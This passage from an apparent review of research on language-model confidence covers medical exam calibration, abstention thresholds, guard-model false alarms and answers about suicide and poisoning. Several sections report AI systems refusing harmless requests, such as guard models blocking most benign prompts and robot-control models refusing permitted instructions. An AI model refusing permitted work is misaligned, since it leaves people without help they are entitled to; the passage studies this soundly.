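None of these experiments trained a model on one subject and then measured its errors on clinical or legal questions. The law school puzzles that Michael and colleagues used test logic and require no knowledge of law. Evidence about whether training on another subject carries over to medicine or law therefore has to come from tests of transfer between other subjects.

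After each of those moves, the model's ranking of its answers held up better than its stated confidence. The model trained on mathematics ranked its factual answers better than before but remained far too confident in them. The checker trained on TriviaQA still helped on NQ-Open, but its threshold let through too many errors. A hospital or law firm might therefore benefit from a model trained this way if it refits the confidence on its own marked questions. Keeping a threshold that came with the model would be unwise.

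Errors on clinical and legal questions can also do more harm than errors on trivia, but the training penalized an error the same way regardless of the harm it could do. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state how much risk they will accept. A developer could multiply the whole reward by a larger number for dangerous topics, and reporting confidence honestly would still be the best policy, but someone would first have to decide how dangerous each topic is.

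The experiments in this section used questions with known answers, but many real questions are incomplete, like the one about a child's dose that leaves out the child's weight. *AbstentionBench*, a 2025 benchmark, covers unanswerable questions, including those with missing information or false premises. According to its subtitle, reasoning models fail on such questions. The good calibration of reasoning models on LifeEval may therefore not extend to incomplete questions from patients and clients.

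An operator can learn more from a test of the finished system than from any of these benchmarks. The test should use the exact prompt the operator will deploy, including its instructions about tone and length. Many organizations ask their chatbots to be brief, and in Moon's experiment one such instruction made a model that had declined 99% of questions answer nearly all of them.

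## Tests on medical questions

Researchers usually test a model's confidence on medical questions with multiple-choice exams, because software can mark thousands of answers. Many of these studies report only calibration error or AUROC. Few also report the error rate among the answers a system gives and how many right answers it withholds, though readers can sometimes calculate these figures from the published numbers.

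### Stated confidence and token probability

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 test of nine models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, on 2,522 questions from the United States medical licensing exam. Each model answered with a letter and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers also recorded the token probability of the letter. All nine models typically stated a confidence of 90 or more, whether they were right or wrong.

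For each model and signal, Bentegeac and colleagues found the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The last three columns of the table show what the results would be if a system gave only the answers above that threshold. These figures are calculated from each model's accuracy and the shares of its right and wrong answers that were above the threshold.

| Model and signal | AUROC | Questions answered | Error rate among answers given | Right answers withheld per 1,000 questions |
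|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, stated confidence | 0.70 | 62% | 5% | 300 |
| GPT-4o, token probability | 0.87 | 72% | 2% | 190 |
| GPT-3.5, stated confidence | 0.52 | 93% | 39% | 30 |
| GPT-3.5, token probability | 0.70 | 54% | 27% | 200 |

GPT-4o got 89% of the questions right, so without a threshold it would make 110 errors per 1,000 questions. A threshold on token probability would cut this to about 14, and one on stated confidence would cut it to about 29. The token probability threshold would also withhold fewer right answers. The two signals had almost the same Brier scores (0.09 and 0.10), so comparing only those scores would miss most of the difference. Even with a threshold, GPT-3.5 would be wrong in more than a quarter of the answers it gave.

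These error rates are probably a little optimistic, since the researchers don't describe testing the thresholds on a separate set of questions. The best threshold for GPT-4o's token probability rounded to 100%. An operator who assumed the probabilities were accurate and set a threshold of 95% would have let more errors through.

Token probability did well here because the answer was a single letter and the models wrote no reasoning before it. It did poorly in a later test by Wang and colleagues, who built the abstention system ProbeGuard. They had Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B explain their answers to questions from MedQA, the same licensing-exam collection. The average token probability of the whole text had an AUROC of 0.40 for Qwen and 0.21 for Llama. Both are worse than chance, so wrong answers tended to have higher probabilities than right ones.

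Some newer models don't provide token probabilities. OpenAI withholds them for its reasoning models, according to *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026). A hospital that licenses one of these models has to use stated confidence or repeated sampling instead.

### Newer commercial models

In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o on 94 multiple-choice cases from a Korean teaching website. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate, at 74%. The website's users, mostly radiologists and trainees, had a median accuracy of 59%.

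Each model answered every case 20 times and stated a confidence each time. The score that worked best overall was an answer's share of the 20 votes multiplied by its average stated confidence. For example, an answer with 12 votes and an average confidence of 80% would score 0.6 × 80% = 48%. This score had an AUROC of 0.83 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.77 for GPT-5. Its ECE was 0.12 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.10 for GPT-5 and 0.19 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Multiplying by the share of votes can lower the average stated confidence but never raise it, which probably partly explains why the score was well calibrated for models that tend to be overconfident.

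Gemini 3 Pro gave only about 24 wrong answers, so its AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.92. The 94 cases would also be too few to certify a strict error limit.

*When Confidence Fails* (August 2026) gives more direct evidence about confident errors. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues asked five models 500 questions from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance exam questions. They counted an error as confident if the model's stated confidence was above 80%.

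| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE | Confident errors, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 81% | 0.04 | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 91% | 0.12 | 18% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71% | 90% | 0.19 | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 91% | 0.17 | 22% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 99% | 0.49 | 50% |

GPT-5 was only slightly more accurate than GPT-4o but made about a fifth as many confident errors. Only 17 of its 86 wrong answers had a stated confidence above 80%, so a system that withheld all answers at or below that level would have stopped four in five errors. But GPT-5's average confidence was 81%, so many of its right answers must also have been near or below the cutoff. The published figures don't show how many right answers the system would have withheld, so it is unclear whether the threshold would be worth using.

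### Warnings and missing answers

Tahermazandarani and colleagues then added warnings to the same questions. The strongest warning said the information might be insufficient and advised caution. The models' average confidence barely changed, and the researchers concluded that the models failed to take uncertainty into account. But the warnings were false, because the questions still contained all their original clinical details, so a model that could answer them had no good reason to become less confident.

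The warnings may also have helped more than the average confidence scores suggest, because a small drop in the average can move many answers from just above a cutoff to below it. With the strongest warning, confident errors fell from 18% to 13% of questions for GPT-4o and from 25% to 16% for GPT-4o mini. Accuracy rose by two percentage points for GPT-4o and fell by two for GPT-4o mini.

In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the right answer with the option "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted choosing it as a correct abstention. GPT-4o chose it 38% of the time, GPT-4o mini 37%, Mistral 24% and GPT-5 19%.

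By this measure GPT-5 looks worse than GPT-4o, but the result reverses when stated confidence is taken into account. GPT-5 gave a wrong answer with more than 80% confidence on 19% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4o. It rarely chose to abstain, but its low confidence would have allowed outside software to withhold most of its wrong answers. (Llama 3's results in this experiment are unreliable, because its published rate of confident errors, 83%, is higher than its published rate of all errors, 80%.)

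This experiment doesn't show how models respond to missing clinical information, because the questions still described the patient in full and only the right option was absent. A doctor who knew the diagnosis would have said that none of the options was right, but the models weren't given that choice. Some may have rejected "insufficient information" because it was untrue.

### Removing a key fact

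Machcha and colleagues built a test called MedAbstain from 1,007 MedQA questions and 1,000 questions from AMBOSS, a private collection on clinical reasoning. They used GPT-4.1-mini to identify the clinical detail in each question that mattered most for the answer and to rewrite the question without it. They also prepared versions of the original and altered questions that included an option to abstain.

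The measure of uncertainty was the length of the conformal list, which is the list of options needed to include the right answer 90% of the time. Giving models the option to abstain lengthened the lists and increased abstention more than removing the key fact did. Larger models, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning made little consistent difference. In Qwen models with an optional reasoning mode, turning it on slightly reduced abstention.

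The longer lists are hard to interpret because an extra option gives every list another possible entry and takes probability away from the other options, so a list could grow even if the model knew just as much. Longer lists also don't mean fewer errors. Accuracy on the altered questions is no better a guide, because the researchers kept the original answer key, so a justified abstention counts as a mistake.

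Human annotators provided a more informative check by reviewing 49 altered questions. They judged that a clinician would have abstained, asked for more information or ordered tests in 38 of them. The model, from the Qwen family, abstained in only 5 of those 38 cases, or 13%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 27%, but even 27% would be worrying in a clinic. The model also abstained in 2 of the 11 cases where the annotators thought an answer was reasonable.

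The prompt may have contributed to the low rate, because it stated that exactly one option was correct and instructed the models to make their best effort to select it. A hospital's chatbot could have different instructions, and Moon's experiments suggest that a single line in a prompt can change abstention by dozens of percentage points. The 13% therefore applies to this model with this prompt, and another combination could do much better or worse.

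### Medical images and open-ended answers

Byun and colleagues tested eight open models on yes/no and open-ended questions about X-rays and other scans, drawn from three collections. All eight models were overconfident, and larger versions were no better calibrated. Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters got 61% right with an average confidence of 94%, and the version with 32 billion got 65% right with an average confidence of 95%. The gap between confidence and accuracy was wider on open-ended questions than on yes/no questions.

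Because Platt scaling can't change the order of the answers, Byun and colleagues added a second source of information. Their method, Hallucination-Aware Calibration, checks whether an answer depends on the image. The model answers the question ten times with the original scan and ten times with a slightly altered copy. Software compares the meanings of the two sets of answers and calculates a score, *h*, that is higher when the answer is more likely to be a hallucination. The corrected confidence is

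q = σ(a·c + b·h + d)

Here c is the model's original confidence, σ is the same function as in Platt scaling, and a, b and d come from fitting the formula to marked answers. In all 160 fits, b was zero or negative, so a higher hallucination score never raised the confidence. Suppose a model gives 95% confidence to two answers, but only one has a high hallucination score. Platt scaling must give both the same corrected confidence, whereas this method could give 50% to the answer with the high score and 80% to the other.

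The next table shows the two kinds of gain separately for stated confidence on open-ended questions. The calibration error is a version of ECE in which each bin holds the same number of answers.

| Model | AUROC: original | Platt scaling | With hallucination score | Calibration error: original | Platt scaling | With hallucination score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
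| InternVL3-8B | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Platt scaling alone achieved more than 90% of the reduction in calibration error, and the hallucination score accounted for all of the improvement in AUROC. AUROC rose by an average of 5.3 points across all models, question types and confidence signals. On yes/no questions, the hallucination score gave inconsistent results, and LLaVA-NeXT's AUROC for stated confidence fell slightly. For these questions, the gap between the logits for "yes" and "no" was a better second signal.

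The method needs only about 100 to 200 marked answers, but it also needs 20 extra answers to each question. Byun and colleagues measured calibration and discrimination but not the error rate among answers given, so their results don't directly show how many errors a clinic would avoid. At an AUROC of 0.77, a wrong answer gets a higher confidence score than a right one in 23% of pairs, so a threshold would let some confident errors through.

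In *OmniMed-Jev*, Tang and Chen (2026) trained a medical image model to return a probability for every option on a list instead of writing its answer as text. They compared it with a text-writing model built from the same base and trained on the same images. The new model's calibration error was up to ten times lower, and its accuracy was about the same, except on counting blood cells, where the text-writing model did better.

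The new model also had more detailed training signals and an extra component, so Tang and Chen can't attribute the whole gain to the change in output. They also had to reconstruct the text-writing model's probabilities from its tokens. The calibration results alone don't show that fewer errors would reach users.

### When every sample gives the same wrong answer

Comparing a model's samples can't reveal an error that the model repeats every time. Wang and colleagues measured how often such errors occur in a medical question-answering system built on Qwen3-8B. The system samples eight answers with explanations. If the answers disagree, it searches medical texts for evidence on the disputed points and samples again, until all eight answers agree or it reaches the limit of eight rounds.

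| Question set | Questions with a unanimous first vote | Unanimous votes that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medical questions | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA, expert-level questions | 29% | 79.0% |

On MedQA, 100 of the 746 unanimous votes were wrong. Agreement was 100% and semantic entropy was zero for all 746, so neither measure could distinguish the wrong votes from the right ones. On the expert-level questions, about four in five unanimous votes were wrong.

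One of the wrong votes concerned a patient who developed a fever, a cough and signs of pneumonia after a week in hospital for a stroke. The correct answer was *Staphylococcus aureus*, but all eight answers gave *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a common cause of pneumonia outside hospitals. One explanation ruled out tuberculosis and another bacterium, but none mentioned how long the patient had been in hospital.

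ProbeGuard looks for such errors in two ways. It first compares the eight explanations, which should give similar reasons if the model knows the answer. Software extracts the concluding sentences of each explanation and checks whether they support one another. ProbeGuard then searches for evidence against the unanimous answer, shows it to the model and asks for eight new answers. The signal is the share that stay the same. In the pneumonia case, the search found texts about infections caught in hospital, and all eight answers changed to the right one.

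The pneumonia case was not typical. On MedQA, the counter-evidence changed the majority answer in 14 of the 100 wrong votes (14.0%) and about 27 of the 646 right ones (4.2%). A system that withheld an answer whenever the majority changed would withhold more right answers than wrong ones, and the error rate among the answers it still gave would fall only from 13.4% to about 12.2%. ProbeGuard gets more information from the test by counting how many of the eight answers changed and combining this count with the comparison of explanations.

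Wang and colleagues also checked that the evidence itself caused the changes. Asking the model to reconsider without showing it any documents changed none of the 746 majority answers, and irrelevant documents changed 1% of the wrong ones. The real counter-evidence, given with a neutral instruction, changed 12.0% of wrong votes and 3.6% of right ones.

### How much the new signals add

Over all MedQA questions, ProbeGuard's combined score had an AUROC of 0.696, compared with 0.512 for agreement in the final round. Final-round agreement is a weak signal by design because the system keeps going until the answers agree. The spread of answers in the first round, a simpler signal, already had an AUROC of 0.681, only 0.015 below the combined score.

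The new signals matter more for unanimous votes, where agreement gives no information. The table shows how well different signals separated the 646 right votes from the 100 wrong ones.

| Signal | AUROC on unanimous MedQA votes |
|---|---|
| Agreement among answers | 0.50 |
| Agreement among explanations | 0.587 |
| Stated confidence | 0.599 |
| P(True) | 0.602 |
| Answers that survive counter-evidence | 0.642 |
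| Average token probability | 0.680 |
| Explanations and counter-evidence combined | 0.685 |
| The same two signals with token probability | 0.730 |

Average token probability did almost as well on the medical questions as ProbeGuard's two signals combined, although it was worse than chance over all the questions. It requires no extra answers, whereas the search for counter-evidence adds a median of 114 seconds to the 72 seconds for the original answer. An operator with access to token probabilities could reasonably try them first, after checking on a set of marked answers that higher probabilities go with correct answers for the relevant group of questions.

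### What the 15% limit covers

Wang and colleagues used Learn then Test to choose a threshold for unanimous votes, with a 5% chance that the certificate would be wrong. They chose the threshold on a random half of the questions, tested it on the other half, and averaged the results over 50 random splits. With an error limit of 15%, the system answered 55.3% of the questions with unanimous votes, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong.

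The study's coverage figures differ because they describe different groups of questions and amounts of data. The system answered 55.3% of the MedQA questions that had a unanimous first vote, which the abstract rounds up to "six in ten". Only 59% of MedQA questions had a unanimous first vote, so this is about 32% of all MedQA questions. When the researchers added more marked questions of the same kind, the system answered 89.2% of the unanimous questions, the abstract's "nine in ten", or about 53% of all MedQA questions.

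A 15% error limit is very high for medical advice. The researchers couldn't certify any threshold at a 10% limit with the original data. They could with the additional data, but the system then answered only 21.9% of unanimous questions, or about 13% of all MedQA questions. Its observed error rate was 6.5%.

Before any abstention, 13.4% of the unanimous votes were wrong, so a system that answered all of them would also meet the 15% limit. Proving this would take roughly 4,500 marked answers under the strict test that Wang and colleagues used, which required p-values below 0.125% because it covered 20 thresholds and two groups of questions. Much of ProbeGuard's gain at this limit is that it needs fewer marked answers to prove that it meets the limit.

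Answering all of 1,000 unanimous questions gives 866 right answers and 134 wrong ones. ProbeGuard answers 553 of them, about 503 correctly and 50 incorrectly, so it avoids 84 errors but withholds 363 right answers. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have avoided 60 errors. If a right answer earns one point and abstaining earns nothing, ProbeGuard scores higher than answering everything only when an error loses more than about 4.3 points. An error about a drug dose could easily deserve a larger penalty than that, but a hospital would also need enough clinicians to handle the withheld questions.

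A better model can help more than a better abstention rule. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a model trained for medical reasoning, was wrong in 6.2% of its unanimous votes on MedQA. Qwen3-8B had a 9.0% error rate even after ProbeGuard withheld almost half of the answers, although the two models didn't vote unanimously on exactly the same questions. ProbeGuard let HuatuoGPT answer 99.7% of its unanimous questions under the 15% limit and 41.0% under a 10% limit.

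### Differences between specialties

An error limit certified for all unanimous questions together may not hold within one specialty. In emergency medicine, 26.2% of the unanimous votes were wrong. After ProbeGuard abstained on some questions, 19.1% of the remaining answers were still wrong, above the 15% limit for the whole group. In endocrinology the figure was only 4.0%. Wang and colleagues suggest that emergencies affecting several organs make the model more likely to give the same wrong answer all eight times.

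The difference could partly be chance, because the samples are small. The set contained only 42 emergency medicine questions with unanimous answers, and 11 of those answers were wrong. However, Tang and Chen cite other work showing that calibration varies across specialties, including a 2026 study by Testoni and Calixto.

Even in the larger samples, Wang and colleagues could not certify a single threshold for a mix of different kinds of questions. They found none for all MedQA questions, unanimous or not, at any limit up to 20%. They also found none for unanimous questions pooled from MedQA and MMLU-Pro, because the error rates of the two sets differed.

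### How far exam questions stand for patients' questions

An exam question gives the relevant symptoms and test results and lists the possible answers, exactly one of which is correct. A patient may write only "I've had a headache since Tuesday, can I take something for it?" without mentioning that they take a blood thinner, which makes some painkillers dangerous. MedAbstain comes closest to this situation, and it found that one model usually answered even when a key fact was missing.

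The list of options in a multiple-choice question also affects confidence. It rules out most of the mistakes a model could make, which may be why Byun and colleagues found more overconfidence on open-ended questions. Even their open-ended answers averaged only about seven tokens. A chatbot's reply to a patient might run to several paragraphs, and a single confidence figure wouldn't show which statement is wrong. Wang and colleagues say they haven't tested their signals on free-text clinical questions.

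Exam results may also overstate how good models are, because old questions and answers often appear online and may be in the training data. A model that has memorized an answer will be both confident and right, which improves its AUROC without making it better at judging a new patient. Newer questions would reduce this problem, but only 22 of the 94 cases that Han and colleagues used dated from February 2025 or later. The most recent commercial models in these tests, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro, came out in 2025, so later models may behave differently.

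A service that answers patients should therefore set its threshold using real patient messages. Clinicians should grade the model's replies and flag messages that are too incomplete to answer. Almost all the tests above allowed only an answer or an abstention, so they don't measure whether a model would have asked the patient with the headache about other medicines.

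## Requests on dangerous topics

In tests on medical questions, the danger comes from wrong answers. When someone asks about poisons, overdoses or explosives, a correct answer can also do harm, because the person may use it to hurt themselves or someone else. A system that handles such questions therefore needs to estimate both the probability that its answer is correct and the probability that giving the answer would cause harm.

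Suppose people ask a chatbot which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. Most of them want to clean a bathroom safely, but a few may want to hurt someone. The model would give both groups the same answer with the same confidence, so developers can't use its confidence to tell them apart. A rule that releases only high-confidence answers could increase the risk of harm, because it would withhold the inaccurate dangerous answers and release the accurate ones.

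The opposite case is a parent whose child has swallowed one of those cleaners. The parent almost certainly means no harm, but a confident but wrong reply that the product is harmless could delay treatment. Here the system needs a good estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct.

*Between Help and Harm*, a study of how language models handle mental health crises, found that accurate answers can be dangerous. When users asked about self-harm indirectly, as if they only wanted information, the models were more likely to give neutral, technically accurate answers that did little or nothing to assess the risk. But the same models could label such messages as signs of a crisis, and a system could use that label to decide how to reply.

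### When to refuse

Developers often estimate the probability of harm with a guard model, a separate classifier that reads a request or an answer and labels it safe or unsafe. Let h be the probability that a request is harmful. Suppose that helping with a harmful request has a cost of 99 and refusing an innocent one has a cost of 1. Helping then has an expected cost of 99h, and refusing has an expected cost of 1 − h. The system should refuse when

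99h > 1 − h, or h > 1 / (99 + 1) = 1%

The refusal threshold is set by the same reasoning as the threshold for answering, but it applies to the probability of harm. The system should give a full answer only if it is confident enough that the answer is correct and the probability of harm is below the refusal threshold, such as 1%. This threshold depends on the topic. If helping with a harmful request is 9 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 999 times as bad, the threshold is 0.1%.

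### Why most flagged requests can be innocent

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A guard model catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 990 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 9% of the flagged requests are harmful.

Refusing all of them is still the better choice at these costs, because 9% is well above the 1% threshold. Answering them would have a total cost of 990 × 99 = 98,010, compared with 9,990 for refusing. The result depends heavily on the prior, which here is the share of all requests that are harmful:

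| Harmful share of all requests | Harmful requests flagged | Innocent requests flagged | Harmful share of flagged requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,000 | 9,000 | 92% |
| 1% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 9,999 | 0.98% |

In the last row, just under 1% of flagged requests are harmful, so the system should answer a flagged request unless it has other evidence of harm. The guard model is equally accurate in every row.

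Reducing false alarms raises the harmful share of flagged requests more than catching the last few harmful requests does. If 1,000 requests in a million are harmful, catching all of them would raise that share only from 9.0% to 9.1%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 50%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a similar figure for fraud detection. If one interaction in 1,000 is an attack, and a defense stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 0.1% of harmless interactions, then 47.4% of its interventions stop real attacks.

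Guard models' false alarm rates can differ widely on real traffic. In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) ran several guard models on 3,000 randomly chosen prompts that Polish users had sent to language models. Human annotators judged the flagged prompts by each guard's own definition of unsafe. The published percentages imply that the smaller Bielik Guard model flagged about 85 prompts and the smallest Qwen3Guard model about 581, with 66 correct flags each. The two groups of 66 may contain different prompts, and nobody checked the prompts that no guard had flagged, so the number of harmful prompts each guard missed is unknown.

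Changing a model to reduce false alarms can make it miss more harmful content. Wróbel and colleagues changed their smaller model's threshold for flagging crime, which reduced the share of the 3,000 prompts it wrongly flagged from 1.2% to 0.63%. But the model's recall (the share of harmful content it caught) fell from 70% to 56% on a separate set of toxic prompts, nearly all about crime.

A guard that flags a great deal can score well on benchmarks because they contain so much harmful text, but on real traffic fewer than one in ten of its flags may be correct. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on another Polish guard model, used one test set in which 43.7% of the items were harmful and another in which all of them were.

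### How well calibrated guard models are

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 sets of prompts and responses. Even the best had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on responses. Several gave most of their labels a confidence above 90%. Calibration was also poor on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. WildGuard, an open guard model, classified these prompts accurately but had an ECE of 34.9%.

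Liu and colleagues found that temperature scaling worked better for responses, while contextual calibration, which needs no labeled examples, worked better for prompts.

*Safety Reconstructed*, by Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), compared 13 guard models, including the paper's own LLaDA-Guard. The table shows seven of them. The last column gives results on harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito.

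| Guard model | Average ECE | Average log loss | Harmless prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 0.33 | 88% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 0.47 | 95% |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 0.48 | 77% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 1.69 | 93% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 0.48 | 80% |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 16.1% | 0.51 | 98% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 25.8% | 0.63 | 28% |

Llama Guard 4 had a slightly lower ECE than Qwen3Guard but more than three times its log loss, which suggests that more of its errors had confidence close to 100%.

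LLaDA-Guard estimates how probable a text would be if it were unsafe and how probable it would be if it were safe. It converts these two estimates into a probability of harm by assuming that half of all texts are unsafe. That assumption may suit a benchmark, but for real traffic the result needs to be corrected for how often requests are harmful. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a reported 99% probability of harm falls to 9% after correction.

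ECE also provides little information about whether a guard can apply a 1% refusal threshold. Requests with a 1% and a 9% probability of harm both get the label "safe", with 99% and 91% confidence. If ECE uses ten equal bins, both fall into the top bin, although the system should answer the first request and refuse the second.

Some guard models produce scores that barely distinguish between degrees of risk. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) studied guard models for images and text. One model that reasoned before giving its verdict produced scores of zero or one 99.8% of the time. When limited to wrongly flagging 1% of harmless items, it kept about a tenth of its recall. A model that gave only a label had smoother scores, and temperature scaling cut its expected calibration error from 4.3% to 1.5%.

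Guards are also less well calibrated on unfamiliar formats, such as logs of an AI agent's actions. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) report that every public guard they tested had an ECE above 30 points on at least one such format. They trained a small guard on 1,000 safety cases, each presented in several formats, and penalized overconfidence more than underconfidence because a human reviewer can handle the uncertain cases. On three unfamiliar test sets, its ECE averaged 35 points lower than that of the model they started from. The training also taught the guard to treat different versions of a case alike, so the penalty may explain only part of the gain.

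These studies compared the guards' verdicts with labels. None of them tested whether better calibration reduced harm to people.

### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal means declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. Granite Guardian 2B blocked 72% of the harmless prompts in Lek and colleagues' test. ShieldGemma 27B blocked only 2%, but it was also poor at detecting harmful text.

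Over-refusal seems rare for ordinary medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) counted explicit refusals of open-ended medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of them, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. In Zulu, GPT-4o refused 2%.

A low refusal rate can also mean that a model is too compliant. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) tested models on medical questions with false evidence and found no refusals in a sample of 1,600 answers, even though some of the questions were potentially hazardous. The false evidence often misled the models.

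Refusals were more common when models had to control a robot. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on harmless instructions for a robot that assists patients. The models refused 11.9% of these instructions on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%.

Harmful text in retrieved passages can also make a model refuse a harmless question, as Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) found in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*. A system that looks up a poison to improve its answer might therefore be more likely to refuse to answer.

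Adjusting the threshold may not solve the problem. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested detectors that read a language model's internal activity. With thresholds set on other data, its main detectors blocked most harmless requests on the same topics as harmful ones. Other classifiers blocked fewer harmless requests but missed many harmful ones.

### Partial answers instead of refusals

A system could also give a partial answer, such as explaining a chemical hazard and how to avoid it without giving instructions that would help someone cause it. Suppose a partial answer has a loss of 4 if the request is harmful and 0.2 if it is innocent. With the same losses for full help and refusal as before, the partial answer is the best choice when the probability of harm is between 0.2% and 17%. Giving partial answers to the 10,980 flagged requests would reduce the total loss from 9,990 to 5,958.

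OpenAI trains models to give partial answers using a method it calls safe-completion, which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. Earlier training taught models to judge whether a request was acceptable. OpenAI's o3, trained that way, fully answered one request about fireworks but refused another that asked for the same information in different words. Safe-completion training judges the answer instead:

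reward = helpfulness × safety

The safety and helpfulness scores both range from 0 to 1. A fully helpful answer with a safety score of 0 gets a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 1 for safety but only 0.1 for helpfulness, giving a reward of 0.1. A safe general explanation with a helpfulness score of 0.6 would get a reward of 0.6. The model can also get a high score by suggesting a safe alternative when it can't help directly.

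Yuan and colleagues compared a safe-completion model with a model trained to refuse. The two differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated their answers to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts related to illicit behavior. The reviewers judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%, with the rest tied. In a larger test with automatic grading, the safe-completion model did slightly worse on clearly malicious requests about illicit behavior.

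In a test on 620 prompts related to biological risks, automatic grading rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many ways besides safe-completion training, so that training may not explain the whole difference.

All these results come from OpenAI's evaluation of its own method. The graders rated how dangerous the text seemed, and some may have missed technical details that an expert would recognize as dangerous. Nobody measured whether the answers led to less harm.

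### Answers about suicide

In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five models 30 questions, 100 times each, through both the public chat website and the API, the interface developers use to build their own products. Clinicians had rated how risky it would be to answer each question. For the highest-risk questions, the models gave direct answers 4.6% of the time on the websites and 24.8% of the time through the API. For questions at the next-highest risk level, the figures were 48.4% and 80.1%.

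The websites may have safeguards that the API lacks, so a developer who builds a game or a tutoring app on the API can't assume the app will behave like the websites. Cantor and colleagues used the API without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), and a product with one might do better.

A direct answer isn't necessarily harmful. In some questions, a person described having suicidal thoughts and asked for advice. The researchers counted a reply with practical help as direct and a bare refusal as indirect. They didn't measure the answers' accuracy or the models' confidence, so the results don't show whether calibration would have helped.

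*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review, describes a study of 29 chatbots. Most offered emergency resources in response to suicide risk but often couldn't give accurate information about them. Someone in a crisis would have no reason to doubt a wrong helpline number and could be left without help. Developers could avoid this error by having software insert the number from a list that staff keep up to date. In another study the review describes, only 4% of chatbot responses to questions about suicide contained evidence-based prevention content, possibly because the chatbots had become too cautious.

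Models have also misjudged how much danger a person is in. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* reviews an experiment in which three older models assessed descriptions of military veterans. They underrated the most urgent cases and overrated the least urgent. GPT-4o recommended hospital admission for every veteran, which gave staff no help in deciding whom to see first. The hypothetical Model A has a similar problem because it gives all its answers the same confidence.

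### Answers about poisoning

Chatbots can explain poisoning well in general terms. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Emergency Toxicology*, ChatGPT's answers were often indistinguishable from those of experts. Chatbots' ward notes vary more in quality. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared notes written by models and by doctors for patients with acute poisoning. On pesticides and biological toxins, ChatGPT scored significantly lower than the doctors, while DeepSeek scored about the same as them. ChatGPT may therefore need a separate confidence correction for these poisons.

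Advising a caller about a particular exposure requires details that the caller may not think to give. Craig Smollin of the California Poison Control System says in Lassen News's *California Poison Control System warns* that the risk depends on age, weight, dose, timing and the exact product. UVA Health's *Instead of AI Try Poison Control* warns that AI models don't reliably ask whether the person exposed is a child or an adult. These specialists' warnings don't measure error rates, but they suggest that a chatbot should ask for missing details before offering any reassurance.

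A referral can be almost as good as a correct answer. In Rutgers Health's *When a pregnant woman accidentally took the wrong medicine*, an AI platform told the woman to contact the Poison Help line, where a specialist could assess her situation. Suppose a correct answer from the chatbot earns 1 point, a referral earns 0.9 and a wrong answer loses 99. The chatbot should then answer the question itself only if it is more than 99.9% sure. Where no such line exists, the threshold should be lower.

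## Trials with people who read the answers

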